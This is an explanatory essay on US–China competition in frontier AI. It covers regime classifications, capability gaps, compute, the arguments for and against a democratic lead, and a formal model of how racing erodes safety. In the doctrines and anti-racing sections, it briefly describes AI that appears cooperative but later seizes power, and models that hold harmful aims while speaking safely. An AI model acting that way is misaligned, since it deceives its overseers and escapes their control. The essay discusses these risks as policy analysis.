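# Democracies, Autocracies and the Governance of Advanced AI: Rivalry and the Prospects for Cooperation

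## The two political systems and the state of advanced AI

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the world's frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The United States is a democracy, where people can remove their rulers in free elections, and courts, a legislature and a free press constrain those rulers while they hold office. China is an autocracy, where no free election can remove the ruling Communist Party. Governments, companies and scholars disagree about how much this difference matters for AI. Some think it should determine who builds the most powerful systems. Others think the dangers of those systems are much the same whoever builds them, and that the two states will have to agree on limits despite their differences.

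### Four kinds of regime

The most widely used measurements of democracy come from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project at the University of Gothenburg that draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. V-Dem scores each country from 0 to 1 on a Liberal Democracy Index, which combines the quality of elections with the strength of the checks on the winners. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) also sorts countries into four types.

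| Regime type | Defining features | Countries, end of 2025 | Share of world population | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections; courts and a legislature that constrain the executive; civil liberties and equality before the law | 31 | 7% | Germany, Japan, Taiwan |
| Electoral democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections; satisfactory suffrage and freedom of expression and association | 56 | 19% | United States, United Kingdom, Brazil |
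| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections for the executive, with too little freedom to make them a fair contest | 57 | 46% | India, Russia, Türkiye |
| Closed autocracy | No multiparty elections for the executive; basic freedoms absent | 35 | 28% | China, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates |

These types divide a continuous scale, and some countries fall very close to a dividing line. Nord and colleagues count 87 democracies, but given the measurement error, 13 of those might be autocracies and 8 of the autocracies might be democracies, so the true number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95. Placing the dividing lines also involves some judgment, and V-Dem's steering committee endorses only the underlying indices, not the four-way scheme.

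China scores among the lowest countries in the world on V-Dem's measures of democracy, but the United States is harder to classify. In 2025 it lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over fifty years, and V-Dem now places it at the upper edge of electoral democracy. The everyday definition of democracy includes courts and a free press, which makes it closer to V-Dem's liberal type than to its electoral one. The United States, the leading democracy in AI, therefore currently fits the everyday definition imperfectly. The two countries' scores are still very far apart, though either could change.

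### Who builds frontier AI

American companies hold the top places in the ranking that the testing company Artificial Analysis published on 17 November (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The strongest Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (maker of the Kimi models), Alibaba (Qwen) and Zhipu (GLM). In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) contrasts three leading American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens of Chinese ones. Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the model's parameters so anyone can run and alter it.

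Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch combines many benchmarks into a single capability score and measures how long a Chinese model took to reach each level that an American one had reached. The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used its own method to test DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). An American government body might have reasons to find an American lead, but its estimate is close to Epoch's independent one.

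The gap between American and Chinese models keeps changing. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models in tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites), and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated the old estimates of a six-to-twelve-month gap as out of date. That proved premature. British and American government testers assessed K3's ability to attack computer systems that same month, and UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that it performed significantly below the most recent frontier models. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) described a lag of up to nine months, citing American export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one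 model on another's outputs so that it picks up some of the other's abilities.

The size of the gap between the leading model and the best Chinese one depends heavily on the test. The website Arena shows users two anonymous answers to the same question and asks which they prefer. In its ranking for 16 to 22 November, as reported in *AI大模型周榜* (2026) by the Chinese technology site IT之家, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3, came 22nd with 1488. Arena's points follow the Elo system from chess, in which a model with a lead of *d* points wins a share 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of its contests, or about 56% for a lead of 39 points. Users comparing the two models would therefore prefer the Chinese one about 44% of the time.

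The gap between models is wider on harder tests. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index so that 60% of it rests on questions or answers that developers cannot see in advance. The gap between the best model overall and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46. Some of the earlier near-parity may have come from training on material that resembled the public tests. Or the new tasks may simply be harder and longer, and the American lead may lie in such tasks. In either case, headlines about parity should be treated with caution.

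This applies especially to gaps in percent. *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (Caixin Global, 2026) cites a gap of 2.7% from Stanford University's annual AI Index, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, gives about 3%, the lowest on record. Gaps this small are compatible with a lag of many months. Percentages mean little on a scale with an arbitrary zero, such as Elo. Kimi K3's Arena score is only 2.6% below the leader's, yet 21 models score higher.

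### Compute, and everyone else

The two countries differ more in compute, the chips and computing time that developers use to train and run AI, than in model scores. The usual measure of training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Epoch AI estimates about 5 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, and 1.5 × 10²⁵ for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released that September, a ratio of about 33 to 1. Epoch AI labels both estimates speculative, and it lists no figure for several leading American models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, because their developers don't publish one. The 2025 figures therefore give only a rough indication of scale.

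Little of this difference shows up in the scores. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, came out four months after Grok 4 and used less than a hundredth of the estimated training compute. It scored 145 on Epoch AI's scale against Grok 4's 147, with overlapping error margins. Evidently, a follower can get close to the leader's level with far less compute than the leader used. This doesn't show that a follower could reach a new level first with the same amount of compute. Since 2023, every model at the top of Epoch AI's scale has been American.

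The two countries also depend on each other for hardware and the materials to make it. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox* reports that the American company Nvidia has 92% of the market for graphics processors, the chips that run most AI. China mines roughly 70% and processes 90% of the world's rare earths, which the electronics industry needs. Each government can therefore hurt the other's AI industry. In 2025, Washington let Nvidia resume selling China the H20, one of its weaker AI chips, as part of a deal in which Beijing eased its limits on rare earths.

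Very little frontier AI is developed outside these two countries. Google DeepMind works partly in Britain, but its parent company is American. France has Mistral, whose Medium 3 model scored about 135 on Epoch AI's scale in May 2025, when OpenAI's o3 scored about 147. The AI Index, as reported by Caixin Global, counts 50 notable models from the United States and 30 from China. Most other states, including rich ones, buy access to frontier AI, host data centres, or use open-weight models that anyone can download. The lag for states using open-weight models is shorter than the figures for China suggest. Epoch AI (2026) finds that since January the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average.

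The two governments also want somewhat different things. Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, observes that Washington measures leadership by computing scale, market value and benchmark scores, whereas Beijing looks at how deeply AI has entered public services and industry. China could trail by eight months in models and still lead in using them. A gap in frontier models matters most to those who expect the models themselves to become decisive.

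### Alliances that cross the divide

Countries do not divide neatly into democracies aligned with the United States and autocracies aligned with China. American companies have gone to the Gulf for land, energy and money, although Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are closed autocracies, in the same category as China. In 2025 OpenAI chose Abu Dhabi for the first foreign site of its Stargate data-centre programme, with the Emirati company G42 as the builder. By then the Emirates had also joined BRICS, the group of large emerging economies in which China has the most weight.

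BRICS includes Brazil and South Africa, which are electoral democracies, as well as China, Russia and India, which V-Dem classes as autocracies. Germany, France and Britain own shares in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which is based in Beijing and has China as its largest shareholder. NATO, which describes itself as an alliance of democracies, includes Türkiye and Hungary, which Nord and colleagues class as electoral autocracies as of the end of 2025.

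Southeast Asian states deliberately work with both democracies and autocracies on AI. Their association, ASEAN, includes closed autocracies such as Vietnam as well as Malaysia, a borderline democracy. It works with Washington on technical standards, with Beijing on China's Global AI Governance Initiative, and with Delhi on infrastructure and skills. Turbov analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including ASEAN, and found them converging on similar aims for AI, such as accountability for automated decisions and protection of personal data. Policy documents are easy to write, and none of these aims addresses the hardest questions about frontier systems. But the convergence suggests that a state's regime type is a poor predictor of whom it will work with on AI.

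This complicates any plan to divide the world by regime. A "democratic" lead that depends on data centres in Abu Dhabi is partly under a monarchy's control. If the United States shared its best systems only with democracies, it would exclude several of its partners and, by V-Dem's measure, India too.

### Why a few months might matter

A lag of seven or eight months would be minor in most industries, but it looks larger to people who expect AI to advance much further. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. American and Chinese companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, have said they are trying to build one or the other.

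In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) sort expert opinion by what experts expect to happen next. The view they call the dominance doctrine holds that AI will at some point do most of the research that improves AI. Whoever gets there first would then improve their AI faster than everyone else, so even a small lead would grow, and the leader would use it to develop new weapons and defences. The leader would end up with a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals.

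Proponents of the extinction doctrine accept most of this but deny that the builders will be able to control the AI they build. They predict loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. This might happen suddenly, when a system that had seemed cooperative seizes power, or slowly, as people hand over one function after another. Proponents of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the military balance or ending human rule.

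Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that many experts hedge across these views, but the categories help explain why people disagree so sharply about the same gap. If the dominance doctrine is right, an eight-month lead could settle which political system shapes the future. On the replacement view, the gap is an ordinary commercial lead. If the builders are going to lose control of the AI, it makes little difference which country built it.

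Fear of the first outcome can produce a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make its rivals less safe, and they respond in kind. In the 1960s the Soviet Union began to build interceptors around Moscow to shoot down incoming missiles. Although the interceptors were defensive, they would have weakened the American threat of retaliation if they had worked. American planners relied on that threat, so they developed missiles that each carried several warheads, and Moscow then faced more warheads than before. This could happen without either government wanting a war, because each doubted what the other would do with an advantage.

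These expectations lead to four positions on AI policy. The first is that democracies should get ahead in AI and stay ahead, because an autocracy with the most capable systems could entrench itself at home and coerce other countries. The second is that the race is the main danger, because it pushes both sides to build systems faster than anyone learns to control them. The third is that all states, democratic or not, should make the rules together, so that two governments and a handful of companies don't decide for the rest. The fourth and bleakest is that no rules will bind and whoever has the most capable AI will prevail, unless rivals can deter one another from trying to gain that lead.

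## The case for keeping democracies ahead

The best-known arguments that democracies must lead in AI come from people who have worked on building it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series whose chapter on China has the title "The Free World Must Prevail". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has defended much the same view in several long essays, starting with *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). The most concrete version is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on where the United States and China could stand in two years' time. Their shared argument goes roughly like this:

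1. AI will soon change the balance of power between states, perhaps decisively.
2. The political system that produces the most capable AI first will shape the rules for its use.
3. Autocrats have always needed people to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse. Powerful AI removes that need, so an autocracy that has it could last indefinitely.
4. When two rivals are close, both hurry, and safety suffers.
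5. A wide lead is therefore safer than a narrow one, because the leader can afford to slow down. It also gives the leader more to bargain with.

If all of this is true, democracies should get a wide lead and hold it.

### How the argument works

The claim about power depends on how much AI speeds up research. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers, and to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. At that rate, each calendar year would bring at least ten years of weapons development, so a lead of two or three years would amount to a gap of 20 or 30. Aschenbrenner sees about the same gap between the American-led coalition and Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the ground war lasted only 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq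 lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

By the same arithmetic, an American lead of seven or eight months would be worth six or seven years of weapons development, which is useful but much smaller than the lead in the Gulf War. Aschenbrenner thinks months could still be enough if AI improves itself very fast, since a few months might then separate roughly human-level systems from much stronger ones. The argument therefore holds only if the lead grows or progress is very sudden.

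Nuclear weapons also complicate the case, because they let a weaker state deter a stronger one. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome this deterrent. He predicts that better sensors would find submarines, tiny drones would sabotage launchers, and robot factories would turn out thousands of interceptors for every missile. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), doesn't know whether nuclear deterrence would hold, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on it. He adds that a country could fall to AI surveillance and propaganda without there ever being a clear moment when firing missiles would make sense.

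A ruler who wants to jail dissidents or fire on a crowd needs police and soldiers to do it. They may refuse, since, as Amodei points out, there are limits to how inhumane most people are willing to be, and they can also turn on the ruler. Obedient machines would do neither. Aschenbrenner observes that no past dictatorship was permanent, and thinks robot police and soldiers under one leader's control could end the risk of coups and uprisings. Amodei thinks this could happen even with a balance of power between states, because several blocs with equally good AI could each repress their own people, who would have no comparable AI to defend themselves with.

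Elected leaders need enforcers too, so the same reasoning applies to them. Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors he fears and democracies with advanced AI second, ahead of other autocracies and of AI companies such as his own. He worries that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He would use AI for national defence except where this would make democracies more like their adversaries, and he rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home.

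A lead gives democracies time to make AI safe. Suppose the leading developer discovers during development that it must pause for six months to make its systems safe, to use Aschenbrenner's figure. With a two-month lead, it would finish the pause four months behind, whereas with a two-year lead it would still be 18 months ahead. Amodei describes the lead as a buffer that democracies can "spend" on care. But months used for safety research no longer provide leverage in negotiations with Beijing, so a lead that has to serve both purposes must be longer than either one requires.

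Aschenbrenner argues that an agreement with China to avoid the race would be unstable because of the risk of breakout, in which one side secretly or suddenly leaves the agreement to gain an advantage before the others can respond. He thinks arms control worked in the 1980s because each side kept thousands of warheads, so a side that cheated by building some more would have gained little. If a few months' lead in AI could be decisive, the incentive to cheat would be much stronger, and each side would expect the other to try. He concludes that only a side that has clearly won the race can offer a stable deal.

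A Chinese strategist could accept most of this argument, including the claims about power, rules, racing and bargaining, and conclude that China must lead. Only the claim about enforcers is specific to autocracies, and it will persuade only people who already think permanent autocracy would be a disaster. An American programme to get two years ahead would look to Beijing like a bid for a decisive strategic advantage, which is roughly how Aschenbrenner describes it.

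### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic expects that by 2028 there will be AI that amounts to a "country of geniuses in a data center", and its paper describes two scenarios for that year. In the one the company hopes for, Washington has tightened its controls on chips and curbed distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, the lead is growing, and all the companies at the frontier are American. American AI runs much of the world economy, while Chinese AI companies sell mainly to a small group of autocracies. Democracies use their AI to find and fix vulnerabilities in their computer systems, which makes it harder for Chinese state hackers to break in and stay in. More countries want to join the leading side, which expands its market and its influence over global rules, and Washington gains leverage over Beijing.

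In the other scenario, Washington has left the loopholes open. Chinese models are a few months behind, but Beijing compensates by deploying them faster in industry, government and the army. Chinese hackers have broken into critical infrastructure in most countries. Huawei and Alibaba run cheap data centres across the poorer parts of the world, and the Party has influence there.

Anthropic's goal is considerably more ambitious than keeping American models ahead, since they are still slightly ahead even in the bad scenario. Their lead in that scenario is a few months, which is not much shorter than today's. The good scenario needs a lead roughly one and a half to three times as long as today's, and the upper end of that range, 24 months, would be far longer than any lead Epoch AI has measured since 2023.

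To get there, it asks for three things:

- **Closing loopholes in the chip controls.** This covers smuggling, Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres, and sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment. American law restricts the sale of chips but not remote access to them. The House of Representatives passed a bill to change that in January 2026, by 369 votes to 22, and the Senate had not passed it when the paper came out in May.
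- **Restricting access to American models.** Anthropic wants Congress to make clear that large-scale distillation through fake accounts is illegal, and wants to make it easier for American companies to share information about such attempts with each other and the government.
- **Promoting exports of American AI.** The more countries run on American chips and models, the fewer customers are left for Chinese ones.

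Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticized Anthropic's paper in his newsletter post *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026). He doubts that there are only two possible futures, or that the world will split into an American and a Chinese system. The American start-up Perplexity, for example, has offered its subscribers a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5. He also doubts that China would win on adoption if its models were nearly as good as American ones. China has giant cloud computing companies, but its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. If AI follows the same pattern, a close race in 2028 would be less dangerous than Anthropic fears. However, cloud computing is only one precedent, and the Chinese government is pushing AI adoption hard.

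### The entente

Amodei proposes an "entente", in which a coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, build quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The term is the title of a paper that the think tank RAND was then preparing. With the resulting AI, the coalition would have military superiority as a stick and a share in the benefits as a carrot, which it would offer to more and more countries in exchange for their support. Amodei compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. Eventually even the worst adversaries would be isolated and better off accepting the deal and giving up the competition. He hopes for an "eternal 1991", after the year in which the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won.

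Two years later, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) spelled out the terms of the coalition. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with each other and jointly deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate their safety rules, approve each other's AI-developed medicines faster, and defend each other with AI-driven drones, cyberdefence and intelligence. Each would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and then admit any country willing to meet its standards, ideally until it included the whole world.

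The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University recommended an alliance of democracies on AI before Anthropic was founded, around the time the United States joined the Global Partnership on AI in 2020. CSET proposed joint controls on chipmaking equipment, shared research and common standards, and noted that the United States and its allies accounted for over two-thirds of the world's research and development. In its survey of more than a dozen allies and partners, 80% of officials said their country considered the United States a reliable partner on AI. The entente depends on that trust, but the survey is now several years old.

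Deciding who could join the coalition would be awkward, since American companies already rely on the Gulf's autocracies for data centres. Aschenbrenner wants American companies to stay out of "dictatorships that offer easy money". Amodei sees some danger that such governments would seize the data centres, but grants that building there could help democracies compete with China. The coalition would have to either give up those sites or admit autocracies. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, rejects the whole strategy as contrary to America's security interests.

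### Values, predictions and claims open to testing

Some of the disagreement, including over whether democracies *should* hold this power, is about values, and no measurement will settle it. Aschenbrenner gives an unusually good argument that they should. He believes in democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are, so he prefers a system that can notice and correct its mistakes. People who disagree about almost everything else could accept this reasoning.

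The case for keeping democracies ahead holds only while they remain democracies. Amodei puts democracies second on his list of dangers, so Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, is unfair to accuse him of dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies. But his programme would still arm democracies first and rely on limits that their own governments would have to accept, and V-Dem has already downgraded the United States, which would lead the group.

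The claims about power and rules are predictions. Anthropic expects a government to get new AI abilities onto the battlefield "in weeks, not years". Ding replies that more than ten earlier technologies with similarly broad uses took far longer to spread through economies. Electricity took decades to change armies, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He also mocks the deadlines, writing that AGI has always been two years away.

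Ding's argument is stronger on how AI spreads than on how it arrives. According to Amodei in June 2026, models that could barely write a line of code four years earlier were writing most of the code at major AI companies. How quickly such abilities matter in a conflict probably depends on the use. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks, and that people then couldn't patch them fast enough. Defenders had to wait for slow organisations, which an attacker with the same list wouldn't have had to do. "Weeks" is therefore believable for hacking, but much less so for anything that requires an army to buy equipment and retrain.

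The remaining claims can already be tested, at least in part: whether surveillance AI lets autocracies rule with fewer enforcers, whether close competition makes developers careless, and whether chip controls widen the gap or soften Beijing's position. The evidence has to fit the claim. Anthropic notes, for instance, that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, but this comparison between two countries is weak evidence of whether either would be more careful with a longer lead. Ding points to a theoretical model by Armstrong and colleagues in which extra competitors can increase or reduce the danger, depending on conditions, when teams don't know how far along the others are. The model varies the number of competitors, so it doesn't refute the claim about a wide lead, but it does show that less competition isn't automatically safer.

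### Whose interests the argument serves

Anthropic would benefit from all three of its requests, since two would hold back its Chinese competitors and the third would promote products like its own. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* (2026) called the paper's timing "no coincidence". Ding accuses the company of using a sense of emergency for its own purposes, and says many of the people best able to criticise the paper now work for Anthropic or hope to. An institute at Fudan University in Shanghai argued in June that Anthropic's safety message strengthens its market position, and pointed to the timing of the company's filing to go public. Nolan's *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (2026) put the expected valuation at almost $1 trillion.

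Anthropic can reply that it has turned away customers. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reported that Anthropic would be the first American AI company to stop selling to companies with majority Chinese ownership, at a cost in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". Amodei put the cost at "several hundred million dollars" in a statement that NDTV reported in February 2026. He has also asked for limits that would bind Anthropic, including a law that would let the government block the release of dangerous models. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, calls that proposal important but is doubtful about a coalition of democracies.

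This partly answers the charge, but both cost figures come from Anthropic. Cutting off Chinese customers also gave the company some commercial protection by making distillation harder, and the chip controls it wants most would reduce Nvidia's sales, not Anthropic's. But Anthropic's commercial interest can't explain why CSET recommended much the same policy before the company existed. That interest is a good reason to check the company's figures and its sense of urgency against other sources, but not to dismiss the argument.

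### What room this leaves for talks with China

None of these writers rules out a deal with Beijing. Aschenbrenner would offer one once it was clear that the United States would win, and he calls hopes for an earlier treaty "fanciful". China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence in return for a promise of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits. He thinks China would agree because it would have no better option, and that the offer might keep it from a last-ditch attack on American data centres.

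Amodei, writing in January 2026, was nearly as sceptical. He argued that if democracies stopped building AI, autocracies would carry on and nobody could make them stop. His main exception was biological weapons, since even dictatorships don't want terrorists to have them. He also wants an international taboo on AI-powered mass surveillance and propaganda, which Beijing would presumably see as aimed at itself. In a paper in May, Anthropic supported talks with Chinese experts on AI safety and said the talks would go best if the United States had a large lead.

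In June Anthropic went further, writing that it would expect to slow down or pause its own development if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Such a pause would need several well-resourced companies in more than one country to take part, and an agreement on what would trigger it, what would end it and who would decide when those conditions were met. Anthropic admitted that checking compliance would be hard. A training run is easier to hide than a missile silo, and a developer that secretly kept going could take the lead. The company promised research on ways to verify a pause. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think the statement was "a genuine call to slow down".

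Anthropic gives up nothing under the offer until somebody can verify a pause, so the offer is weak evidence of the company's intentions. But it does change the argument, because in January Amodei treated stopping as impossible, and by June the company treated it as a verification problem, which people can work on before either side has won. The two halves of the policy may conflict. Ding warns that tighter chip controls will make cooperation with China harder, especially if a future agreement relies on checks that run on the chips themselves. He grants that the controls may be justified anyway, but wants their supporters to acknowledge this drawback.

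## The case against racing for the lead

Opponents of an AI race think the race is more dangerous than a rival's victory. They can hold this view even if they distrust the Chinese Communist Party and expect AI to be powerful. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most-cited AI researchers and chair of an international scientific report on AI safety, takes this position in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, though he strongly prefers democracies. He worries that AI could keep autocrats in power, or even help bring about an autocratic world government. But he argues that if people lose control of a superintelligence, their preferred political system won't matter, because a rogue system "would not respect any border". Washington and Beijing therefore each have a selfish reason to want the other country's developers to be careful.

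This argument gives the two governments a common interest, but it doesn't establish how large the danger is. Both could agree that losing control would ruin them and still race, if each trusted its own engineers to prevent it. Bengio himself fears that leaders will worry more about a rival's supremacy, which is familiar from centuries of war, than about loss of control, which still sounds speculative.

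### Tegmark's answer to the entente

Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars* (2024) replies to Amodei's plan for an entente of democracies. Tegmark expects that if the West follows this plan, China will almost certainly do the same, and both will cut corners on safety. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but Tegmark calls this a "suicide race" because both sides lose as soon as either finishes.

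That conclusion depends on his premise that developers are closer to building AGI than to controlling it. He argues that companies have mostly trained their models not to *say* bad things, which is different from training them not to *want* bad things. If he is wrong, and developers can usually control what they build, the race is an ordinary arms race with some chance of disaster, and the size of that chance matters a great deal.

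Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and that helps them with specific goals. Each country would set safety standards for it, as countries already do for drugs and aircraft. Developers would have to quantify the risk, as jet engine makers do when they show a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour. Nobody could release AGI until someone could do that for it. Tegmark thinks countries could start without a treaty. Neither the American government nor the Chinese Communist Party gains by letting a company build something that would remove it from power, so each should impose the standards in its own interest. They could then harmonise their rules and press other countries to follow.

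In the comments, one reader objected that Tegmark had only given safe AI a new name, and another that a harmless assistant could still help someone build a dangerous system. Tegmark answered that the standards would have to ban unrestricted assistants too. A third reader pointed out that some people think permanent authoritarianism is much more likely than extinction and might still want to race. Tegmark replied that even then, building AGI without a convincing plan to control it would be crazy. His reply is persuasive if loss of control is very likely, but much less so if the chance is a few percent.

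### Three risks of a race

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) names three risks of racing: a rival could overtake the United States, the race could set off a war, and people could lose control of the AI. The first two are reasons not to race even if people keep control of the AI.

At most one side can win the race, and nothing guarantees that it will be the United States. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing for superintelligence now, but think that American talk of a race could push it into one. The leader's work can also help its rival, because models can be stolen. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of computer security in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), on which AI companies reach level 2 or 3. A company could reliably stop a determined, well-funded state from stealing its model only at the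 highest level.

A race could lead to war through miscalculation. Governments can count missiles, but they can't easily count AI capabilities, so Rendall and colleagues think both sides could enter a conflict expecting to win. One side might not know, for example, that hackers had already broken into its systems. Faster automated weapons would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and a state falling behind might hand nuclear launch decisions to machines. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand that partly automated these decisions.

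Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, go further and argue that racing defeats its own purpose. Their title refers to the project that built the first atomic bombs. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a similar programme for AGI. Katzke and Futerman grant two assumptions behind the case for racing: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. A nuclear-armed rival would then have good reason to attack American data centres before the project was finished. They see only three ways out:

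- The rival might not understand what superintelligence could do. But then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States wouldn't need to race either.
- The project might stay secret. But it would need huge data centres, a great deal of electricity and many researchers, all of which are hard to hide.
- The rival might hold off because it expected to win. But then the race would be close, and nobody would have time to spare for safety.

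Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a rival would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not do enough damage, and it is hard to imagine a government bombing a nuclear power over computer research. This could change if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly, and the United States has risked nuclear war before, over Soviet missiles in Cuba. So the trap works only if both governments believe in superintelligence about as firmly as Aschenbrenner does. A government that doesn't believe in it has little reason to attack or to race.

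Katzke and Futerman apply the same reasoning to loss of control. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be a mortal danger to its owner if it escaped control. A lead large enough for such a victory probably requires sudden progress, because gradual progress would give rivals time to copy the technology or interfere with it. But sudden progress also leaves developers the least time to work out how to control what they have built.

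Supporters of racing can reply that safety research needs powerful AI to study, so slowing down would slow safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of AI before a stronger one arrives. A race might make more money and AI labour available for safety work, but they expect most of both to go into making AI more capable. They also point out that a test which finds a dangerous system is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping.

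Winning the race might also destroy what the winner was defending. Whoever controlled the system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would have the same overwhelming advantage over the rest of the country as over foreign armies. Katzke and Futerman think this advantage would make a coup far more likely to succeed, and that a fast, secret project would leave the public no chance to prevent one. Amodei has a similar worry but still wants democracies to build the technology first.

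### Why competitors cut precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how a race affects safety. *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

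Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. At *e* = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When *μ* is small, almost any team can win by cutting precautions.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. Each then has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and each victory it takes from a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the victories it would have had anyway are now riskier, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost, which happens at

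*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if this number is above 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*, so it rises with both the number of teams and their enmity. The model's formulas give these chances of disaster for *μ* = 2:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
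| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the danger grows when teams know more about their own capabilities or their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak will cut precautions to catch up. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. This is awkward for arms control, which depends on states knowing what their rivals are doing. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder trust.

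Adding teams to the race can reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With *μ* = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1% with five. Only weak teams take big risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

Both sides can find support in this model. Aschenbrenner and Amodei describe an autocracy's victory as close to a permanent disaster, which corresponds to an enmity near 1 in the model, and high enmity makes every team less careful. But when all capabilities are known, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, *e*, so a team that is far enough ahead can be completely safe and still win, which is Aschenbrenner's argument for a wide lead.

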